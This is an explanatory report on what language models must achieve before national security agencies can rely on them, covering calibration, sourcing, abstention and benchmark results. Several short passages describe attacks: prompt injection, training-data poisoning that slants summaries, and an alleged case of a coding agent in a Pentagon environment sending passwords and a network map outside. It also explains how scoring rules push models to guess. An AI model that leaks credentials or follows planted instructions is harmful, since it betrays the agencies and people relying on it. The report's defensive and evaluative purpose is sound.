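# What large language models need before national security agencies can rely on them

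## What have experts and officials asked of language models before relying on them?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on such models. Defence, intelligence and security agencies use them to draft, search, summarise and translate, and increasingly to help with analysis and planning. Mistakes in this work can do far more harm than mistakes in an ordinary office, and foreign governments have reasons to cause them. Since 2023, researchers and officials have therefore been setting out what a model would have to do before an agency could rely on it. They repeatedly ask for five properties: stated confidence that matches how often the model is right, sources that a reader can check, resistance to manipulation, judgements that stay the same when the substance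 of the question has not changed, and a record detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the work.

### From predicting words to carrying out tasks

In training, developers give the model text with the continuation hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The developers then adjust the model's internal numbers so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability. They repeat this an enormous number of times. When a user types a question, the model treats it as the text so far and continues it. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the continuation is true. Gleeson (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, emphasized the word "mimic" because the answer resembles the product of human intelligence but is produced without any understanding of the data. A fluent statement that is false, or that has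 no basis in the model's sources, is commonly called a hallucination.

Agencies have little use for next-word prediction as such. As Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, point out, they want abilities that seem to come along with it, such as boiling down a stack of mission reports, and researchers still argue about what those abilities amount to. (Both authors work at the US Air Force Institute of Technology and write in their own names. Their paper came out in its published form in 2025.)

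Retrieval-augmented generation is one of two additions that turn a bare model into something an agency would field. Software searches a document collection and places the best passages ahead of the question, and the model answers from them. The US Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, uses a curated base of approved process documents, so a recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Retrieval narrows where an answer can come from, but the model can still misread a passage, and retrieval is only as good as the collection.

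An agent is a model that can take actions through tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the task is done or something stops it. Unlike a chatbot without tools, an agent can therefore directly affect other systems when it makes a mistake. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes a WIRED investigation alleging that a contractor's personal coding agent ran inside an unclassified Pentagon environment for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture says that independent investigators found the allegations to be without merit.

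A "system" here means the model together with its instructions, document search, tools, filters and user interface. The same model can do well in one system and badly in another, so an agency can't tell from testing the model alone how well its system will perform.

### What agencies use them for, and how much

The most complete public figures are for GenAI.mil, the portal through which the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) offers commercial models to its staff. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude was not added, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

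On 23 September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that up to 2 million people use the portal each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives that number as a minimum rather than a maximum. Stanley said that about 80,000 people across the department used AI before the launch. The department employs some 3.5 million people.

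Officials keep changing what they count, so these figures should be treated with some caution. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of 1.5 million people using AI "every day". The same month, the Department of War (2026) wrote that 1.6 million people "have used" the portal, which is a running total and a much weaker claim. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave a figure of 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 prompts per person since the launch. Some of those users had only just joined, but this is hardly daily use. The portal has spread very widely, but it is less clear how regularly people use it.

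People use the portal mostly for paperwork. Vincent lists document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages, while some service members doubted that it did more than any commercial chatbot. If the model gets a travel form wrong, somebody sends it back. The person who asked usually knows the subject, the error is easy to see, and fixing it takes an hour.

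Caballero and Jenkins report that by 2024 thousands of analysts across the eighteen US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open-source material and answers follow-up questions. *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes models that summarise the output of wargames, which can be too bulky for experienced staff to work through. People normally read an analytic product because they know less about the subject than its writer, so an error can pass into a briefing and then into other people's judgements without anyone noticing for months.

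Language models are also used close to operations. During the 2026 war with Iran, specialists on the floor of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 small applications in two weeks, according to an interview with the command's chief data and AI officer relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). One found and summarised State Department cables relevant to access, basing and overflight. Another gave the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, which the official said used to take four to five person-hours. Planning tools such as COA-GPT, a research prototype that drafts courses of action, would bring models closer still to operations. COA-GPT's developers tested it in the video game StarCraft II.

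The same kind of task can fall at different levels (office work, analysis, operational decisions). Summarising a training manual is office work, but a summary of diplomatic cables for a wartime commander can feed directly into a decision about where aircraft may fly. Caballero and Jenkins warn that a hallucination in a mere summary could be catastrophic during armed conflict if senior commanders act on it. The stakes depend on who will act on the text, how soon, and whether anyone can undo the result. Some tasks are harder to place, such as writing reports to Congress, which Pentagon officials have boasted of using the portal to do (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This looks like paperwork, but legislators rely partly on such reports to oversee the department.

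### The lists of demands

The first assessments came within months of ChatGPT's release. *What ChatGPT Can and Can’t Do for Intelligence* (Coulthart, Keller and Young, 2023) tested it on intelligence tasks in June 2023 and saw it as a preview of disruption to come. That year, the chief data scientist of the UK signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who publishes as Adam C, wrote an article with Richard Carter for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to Wavell Room's *AI Spy*, the Telegraph reduced the article to the claim that chatbots could replace only "extremely junior" analysts.

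The January 2024 version of *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (Adam C and Carter, 2024) discusses five possible uses: office assistance, software development, early drafts of intelligence reports, knowledge search across very large collections, and text analytics. A model might write the first draft of a report, as a junior analyst would, provided that someone supervises it and revises the draft heavily before release.

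They then say what would have to improve. Some of these requirements apply to any chatbot. It should follow instructions, avoid producing convincing falsehoods, and do no harm through bias or error. They add that a user who has less expertise than the tool may simply accept the falsehoods it produces. If so, the people with the most to gain from a model's help are also the least able to catch its mistakes.

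The rest of the list is specific to national security:

- The model must reliably give verifiable sources.
- It must explain how it came to its conclusions, and analysts must be able to ask which evidence supports a conclusion and which contradicts it.
- Its knowledge must be quick to update, since training locks in whatever was known at the time.
- It must handle complex chains of reasoning, and reason across images and other media as well as text.
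- It must be much harder to tamper with.

Caballero and Jenkins set requirements that depend on how a model is used. If it summarises in wartime, the most important requirement is that it doesn't hallucinate. If it recommends strategy, people need to see how it reached its recommendations, or they can't meaningfully oversee it. If it can reach classified material, the main concerns are data privacy and prompt injection (text that an attacker places in the model's input, often inside a document it reads, to redirect its behaviour). This seems the better way to draw up a list of requirements, because an agency that wants a search tool for its own regulations shouldn't have to wait for a model that can justify a campaign plan.

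Caballero and Jenkins are also more hopeful than their long risk section suggests. Large defence bureaucracies already pass information up through many offices, each of which condenses it and can garble it. They want researchers to compare a model's hallucinations with the errors that these chains of people introduce. This is a fair request, and critics of the models often skip the comparison. A model that gets 3% of its statements wrong may be better or worse than what it replaces. They are sceptical about using models for strategic planning, because no textbook holds the right answers for a model to learn from, and a written plan is only as useful as the people who carry it out can make it. They conclude that models suit supporting roles and should not lead strategic decisions. But their own example of the wartime summary shows that these roles are hard to separate, since a decision-maker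 can settle on a decision after reading a single supporting document.

In the opening pages of *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), the chair of the UK's Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ raise the "difficult question" of what must be in place before AI-enriched insights can go into national security assessments. Experts also disagreed about the technology's potential. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the US think tank SCSP, devotes an appendix to their differing views. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, judged that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles, and in August 2023 the Pentagon set up a task force to look for low-risk uses. The Space Force banned the tools for official work that October, but two years later the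 department was offering them to all its personnel.

### The standard that already existed

The most detailed list is older than any of these, and its drafters had people in mind. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), governs written analysis in all US intelligence agencies. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of tradecraft, which in brief require an analytic product to:

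1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources;
2. express and explain uncertainty, with a fixed scale of probability terms;
3. keep information apart from assumptions and judgements;
4. weigh alternative explanations;
5. be relevant to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgement has changed or stayed the same since earlier products;
8. make accurate judgements;
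9. use visual information where it helps.

The directive applies to analytic products and has no exemption for machine-written text, so an agency that lets a model write a first draft must still meet all nine standards. Some of them suit language models well enough, since models write clear prose easily. Others are harder to meet because a model presents facts, assumptions and judgements in the same tone, and a reader can't tell them apart by style.

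The directive's eighth standard says analysts must not avoid difficult judgements just to lower their risk of being wrong. Developers can make a model look very reliable by having it abstain, or decline to answer, whenever the evidence is thin, but thin evidence is normal in intelligence work. A model that abstained from all but the easy questions would score well on accuracy and still fail to meet the directive.

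ICD 203 is also useful to a buyer because agencies already have some practice at scoring analysis against its standards. Each agency must run a regular programme that grades its products, and ODNI distributes rating criteria for this purpose. Buyers therefore don't have to devise criteria for language models from scratch.

### What makes this setting harder

Researchers find out what a commercial model can do partly by publishing their tests so that others can repeat and criticize them. Secrecy prevents most of this. The Transportation Command figures, for example, come from one official in one interview. Many details of the other tools are classified, and The Vanguard USA found no second independent report of the 33 applications. The figures may well be right, but outsiders have no way to check them, and no figure for how often the 15-second summary left out something important.

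More then depends on checkers inside the government, and the Pentagon has few of them. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts for the job by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, while the department was preparing to offer chatbots to three million people.

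The second difficulty is that an opponent gains from a model's errors in intelligence work and would like to choose them, whereas in most offices the errors fall more or less at random. Caballero and Jenkins cite experiments in which attackers corrupted training data so that a model's summaries leaned towards the attacker's point of view, and others in which adding a short phrase to the input disrupted a model that grades text. An opponent who can do this to a command's tools can set them up to fail well before a battle. Dover says in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that the field has no mature way to avoid such manipulation, and that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to it. An average error rate measured on inputs that nobody has tampered with therefore understates the risk in intelligence in a way that it wouldn't for a bank's customer helpline.

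Many of the networks are also cut off from the internet, including SIPRNet, which carries classified information, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material. The Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet, is connected. The models on GenAI.mil are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports plans to take the portal to higher classification levels, and on 27 October 2026 Michael ordered a study of how to bring commercial AI and cloud services onto classified networks (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*). The CIA had already adopted a Microsoft model in an isolated cloud by 2024. But on such a network the vendor can't watch for trouble or send a fix overnight, the model can't search the web, and the version in use may lag behind the one that outside researchers have tested. Isolation also doesn't fully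 protect a network. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker quoted by IBTimes UK, warns that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently once someone moves it to a classified one.

Another problem hardly exists outside government. Harmless facts can become secret when combined, and these systems are meant to combine facts. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom. A system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected, and a user asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days. Its answer is an assessment that no single document contained, so somebody has to decide how to classify it.

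### Which demands time has overtaken

Two items on the 2024 list from Adam C and Carter look dated. One is rapid updating, which they expected to come partly from smaller models that a community would train on its own data. Retrieval has largely met that need instead. The model isn't retrained, but GenAI.mil lets users add their own documents and search the web, so an answer can draw on that morning's report. Some of the need remains, but it now concerns the material the model retrieves. BGR found service members worried that the portal's default use of cached Google results could corrupt its answers, and on an isolated network the material is only as current as whatever someone last loaded.

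The other is complex reasoning, for which Adam C and Carter thought developers might need hybrid designs that join neural networks to symbolic logic. Commercial models have since become good enough at multi-step work that soldiers build agents on the platforms that offer them. In November 2026 Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. This figure comes from the agent's builder and measures time, not correctness, but an agent that could not complete a series of connected steps would not save 85 hours. The ability to reason at length is no longer the main obstacle, although whether the reasoning is right in a given case remains open.

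Better reasoning has done much less to meet the other demands. A stronger model can still cite a document that doesn't support its claim, or sound equally sure of a fact and a guess. It can still follow instructions an enemy has planted, perhaps more competently than before. And an explanation that reads well doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way. But a buyer can turn nearly all of these demands into something to count.

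| Demand | Who made it | Property | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express uncertainty, and don't duck hard judgements | ODNI | Calibration and abstention | Of claims given 80%, the share that prove true; the share of answerable questions that the model declines |
| Avoid convincing falsehoods | Adam C and Carter; Caballero and Jenkins | Hallucination rate | The share of statements that are false or have no basis in the sources |
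| Give verifiable sources and describe their quality | Adam C and Carter; ODNI | Attribution | The share of claims with a source that opens and supports them |
| Resist tampering and protect sensitive data | Adam C and Carter; Caballero and Jenkins | Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which an attacker gets the behaviour or the data sought |
| Stay objective, and account for changed judgements | ODNI | Consistency | How often the judgement changes when only the wording, or another irrelevant detail, does |
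| Show how a conclusion came about | Adam C and Carter; Caballero and Jenkins | Auditability | The share of past outputs for which an independent reviewer can establish the inputs, the actions and the version |
| Update quickly | Adam C and Carter | Currency | Accuracy on events later than the model's training, on the network where it will run |
| Handle complex reasoning | Adam C and Carter | Task accuracy | The share of many-step tasks completed correctly, next to the people who do them now |

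## Can a model say how sure it is?

Almost any chatbot will give a percentage if a user asks how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence turn out to be true. People act on the odds in an intelligence assessment, so a model that states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time will mislead them even though most of its answers are right.

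Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and a model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer is mediocre but perfectly calibrated. One that is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence is far more accurate, but overconfident. Calibration also differs from separation, which means that right answers tend to have higher stated confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure separation with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

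A model's confidence scores can usefully separate its successes from its failures without being calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry where it put its chance of success at 50% or more, and gave a probability for each. It then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, which means that a conjecture it settled had a higher score than one it didn't about 71% of the time. This ranking would help a mathematician decide where to start even if every score were 20 points too high. An analyst with time to check only ten of a hundred machine-written claims could use a ranking in much the same way, but someone reading a single estimate needs it to be calibrated.

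### The scale analysts already use

The fixed scale of probability terms in ODNI's ICD 203 has seven steps:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
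| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should keep to one column of terms. If they mix the two in a product, they must state in it that both columns express the same probabilities. The scale has no term for 0% or 100%.

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from analytic confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgement, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. A product must not combine the two in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that a missile test is likely this month" breaks this rule. An acceptable version would be "A missile test is likely this month. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which rests on two independent reports."

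Likelihood and confidence can vary independently. An analyst with excellent sources inside a divided parliament might call a vote a roughly even chance and have high confidence in that judgement. With one doubtful informant, the same analyst might call a coup very likely and have low confidence. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces definitions from the Director of National Intelligence, in which high confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources, and low confidence means fragmentary, poorly corroborated or questionable information.

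Machine-learning researchers and intelligence analysts use the word "confidence" differently, and a buyer should settle which meaning applies early. Researchers mean the probability that an answer is right, which ICD 203 treats as likelihood. If a screen showed "high confidence" beside a model's 90%, an intelligence reader would take it to mean that the sources are good, when the number may have nothing to do with sources.

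### Two measures and a worked case

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share that proved right. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers there:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, cₖ is the average stated confidence in the bin, and aₖ is the share of its answers that were right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result depends partly on how many bins the tester chooses.

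The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. A forecaster who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25.

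Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| Stated | Answers | Right | Share right | Part of calibration error | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81 = 21.0 |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 42 × 0.09 + 18 × 0.49 = 12.6 |
| 50% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 | 40 × 0.25 = 10.0 |
| All | 200 | 143 | 71.5% | 0.105 | 43.6 / 200 = 0.218 |

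The model's calibration error is 0.105 and its Brier score is 0.218. It is overconfident when its stated confidence is high and underconfident when its stated confidence is low. It used three different terms from the ICD 203 scale ("very likely", "likely" and "roughly even chance") for groups of answers that were all correct at rates the scale calls "likely".

Suppose the model had instead attached 71.5% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.204, but an analyst could not use the percentage to tell which answers were more likely to be right. A buyer who asks only for a low calibration error can therefore get a system that gives every answer the same confidence.

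The Murphy decomposition helps show what has gone wrong. It splits the Brier score into reliability (the squared calibration gaps), minus resolution (how much the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate), plus uncertainty (how mixed the outcomes are). Here it gives 0.016 − 0.002 + 0.204 = 0.218. Resolution is close to zero because the groups' success rates of 75%, 70% and 65% hardly differ, and the AUROC is only 0.55. Relabelling the groups with their true success rates would remove the calibration error, but it wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better, so the Brier score would fall only to 0.202.

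### Where the number comes from

Software can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, the probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, these are the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. The method works well on a model that has only been trained to predict the next word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions at that stage and less so after reinforcement learning, the later training in which developers reward preferred outputs. Many vendors of closed models also restrict access to these probabilities. In free text, the probabilities depend on wording as well as fact, so "the ship sailed on Tuesday" and "the vessel left port on Tuesday" split the probability between them although they make the same claim.

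Most users ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models pick up the language of certainty and doubt from human writing, but not the success rates that go with it. The software also picks the reply at random from several possible ones, so asking the same question again may produce a different percentage. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) concludes from this that a reported number can't directly reveal a model's degree of belief, even if it has one. Small models do worst, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that those with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also reports that their token probabilities distinguish right answers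 from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

A model's internal activity may well contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity carries a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that the direction representing stated confidence is almost unrelated to it (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). Reading the internal signal and steering the stated number to match it lowered calibration error. An agency can only do this with a model whose internals it can access, so the method is of little use to an agency that rents a commercial model over a network connection.

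Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. When a model lacks the knowledge, its answers tend to vary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article to the 2025 paper, describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. Disagreement is a good warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence because some errors recur. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

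An agency can also correct the model's probabilities afterwards, using a set of questions with known answers. Temperature scaling makes the probabilities more or less extreme so that they better match how often the model was right on those questions. Conformal methods return a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Both methods depend on new questions resembling the old ones, and questions that arise in a crisis tend not to.

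### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to two stages of development. During next-word training, the model's penalty falls whenever its probabilities move closer to the real frequencies in text, so training pushes it towards calibration. But some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no basis for picking the right one from 365 dates. It produces a date anyway, because a sentence that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with one.

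The paper compares two tasks, writing a valid statement and sorting statements into valid and invalid. Leaving aside some small terms, a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate at sorting. For arbitrary facts, the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model with no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many of the facts that intelligence analysts care about, such as a colonel's new posting or the location of a workshop, probably appear once or not at all.

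This limit applies to one stage of training, not to finished products. A program that looked answers up in a database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training reduces false statements, though *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) noted that it also makes models somewhat less calibrated.

Models still guess after later training largely because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always raises the expected score. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything, got more than three-quarters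 of its answers wrong, and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for an error in the question itself. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t above which the model should answer, then gives one point for a right answer, none for declining, and subtracts t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) if it answers, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores +0.2 on average and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2.

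Reward training may also make models overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that training models to imitate good examples tends to produce calibrated confidence, while common reward methods induce overconfidence. But this seems to depend on the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models on questions drawn from news events and rewarded them with five proper scoring rules. The logarithmic rule produced the lowest calibration error, and the Brier rule the best separation. Developers can evidently train for either property, so buyers have good reason to say which one they want.

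### What abstention costs

Declining to answer reduces both errors and coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, testing four frontier models at default settings on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They then added a check in which the model answers twice and judges whether its two answers agree, and the system declines if they don't. The percentages below follow from the published scores, to within a point of rounding.

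| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The share of questions GPT-5 answered fell from 93% to 56%. Its wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, and its right answers fell by 7 percentage points. This looks like a good tradeoff for an intelligence agency, but an ordinary leaderboard would record the change as a loss for all four models. The questions are deliberately obscure, so the error rates don't show what an analyst would see on routine work.

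The researchers also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

How much abstention improves accuracy depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the worked case declined whenever its confidence was 50%, it would lose 26 right answers to avoid 14 wrong ones, and accuracy on the remaining questions would rise only from 71.5% to 73.1%. A tester should therefore report accuracy together with coverage, the share of questions answered, and count the answerable questions that the system declined. Low coverage would reveal a system that fails to make the difficult judgements ICD 203 requires.

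### Recent measurements

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a probability with every answer. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst with 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

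The study concludes that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated, but for the top models this rests on a difference that disappears when scores are rounded to three decimals. The human's results are better evidence that accuracy and calibration differ. That person answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had nearly as good a Brier score, which is only possible if the human's stated probabilities matched the answers better. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can score well partly by getting more of the mathematics right.

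No model could work out the answers to some of the questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. On these questions, the stronger models stated 25% confidence and were right somewhat more often than that. This is encouraging because it means they can lower their stated confidence when information is obviously missing. They may do less well when information seems to be present but isn't.

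Results on one task don't carry over to another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, published three months later, tested whether six frontier models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. In five of the six, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Some models consistently stated higher confidence than others, so the score mostly indicated which model had produced it. To find out whether confidence scores work for attributing documents, an agency has to test them on that task.

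Forecasting questions are a particularly clean test of a model's confidence because the answers don't exist when the model is trained. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after 1 October 2025. The models were right 64–69% of the time, but their average confidence was 74–82%. When their confidence was above 90%, their error rates ranged from 15% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 32% (Qwen3-235B).

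Nel's headline calibration errors, which run from 0.120 to 0.395, deserve less trust. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "yes", but several models seem to have given their confidence in whichever answer they chose. GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% for only one question in 300, although 60% of the questions resolved "no". Misreading the prompt this way makes a model look much worse than it is, and it could easily happen in an agency's own test.

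A larger study, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026), tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from another market, Polymarket, without search or background information. On the later questions, which begin on 30 June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. That is only 0.024 to 0.033 better than the 0.216 scored by always giving the overall share of "yes" outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. These results may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026 and may include some of the outcomes.

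The large gap in the geopolitics results, 0.102 for Opus 4.1 and 0.229 for Opus 4.6, comes from only 34 questions, which is too few to support a conclusion. A more useful finding is that the models' squared errors on the same later questions had an average correlation of 0.62. Agreement among three models on a forecast is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analysts.

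A complete forecasting system can do much better than a model on its own. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system, built on language models, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026) compiles 2024 scores for that benchmark, where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best model 0.136, or 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast. These scores aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because some sets of questions are easier than others. The AIA Forecaster result comes from the system's own developers, but it suggests that an agency shouldn't judge a forecasting system by the model inside it.

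### What a model means by "likely"

Intelligence products mostly express likelihood in words, so it also matters what probability a model assigns to each word. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate eleven such expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the replies with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher values. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree widely about this word, and ICD 203 leaves it off its scale.

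These results concern words on their own, but context also matters. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models read the same expression as a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true, a bias substantially larger than in people. An older study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words of probability but not others, and also diverged from them in Chinese contexts. This would matter to an agency that translates Chinese reporting.

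A model can also define "very likely" correctly and still use it badly. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimated the probability behind the phrases that models use in their own answers. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "almost certain" meant a probability of 0.677, "I think" meant 0.710 and "very likely" meant 0.355, which the ICD 203 scale would call "unlikely". GPT-4o is an old model, and some of the values are so extreme (0.000 for plain "likely") that they probably rest on a handful of uses. An agency still needs to run this test, because checking whether a model can define the phrases would not reveal the problem.

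The simplest fix is to have the system choose the word instead of the model. The model produces a number, and the system corrects it against the agency's scored record and looks up the matching ICD 203 term in a table. The words will then at least be consistent, and testers can check the numbers.

### When nobody ever learns the answer

All of these measures require a known correct answer. Many intelligence questions never get one, such as what a leader intended before changing course or whether a suspected source was a double agent. Calibration can't be scored on such questions, and good scores on other questions are imperfect evidence, because questions that resolve cleanly tend to have more information behind them. Prediction markets favor questions that resolve cleanly, because traders won't bet on something that nobody can settle.

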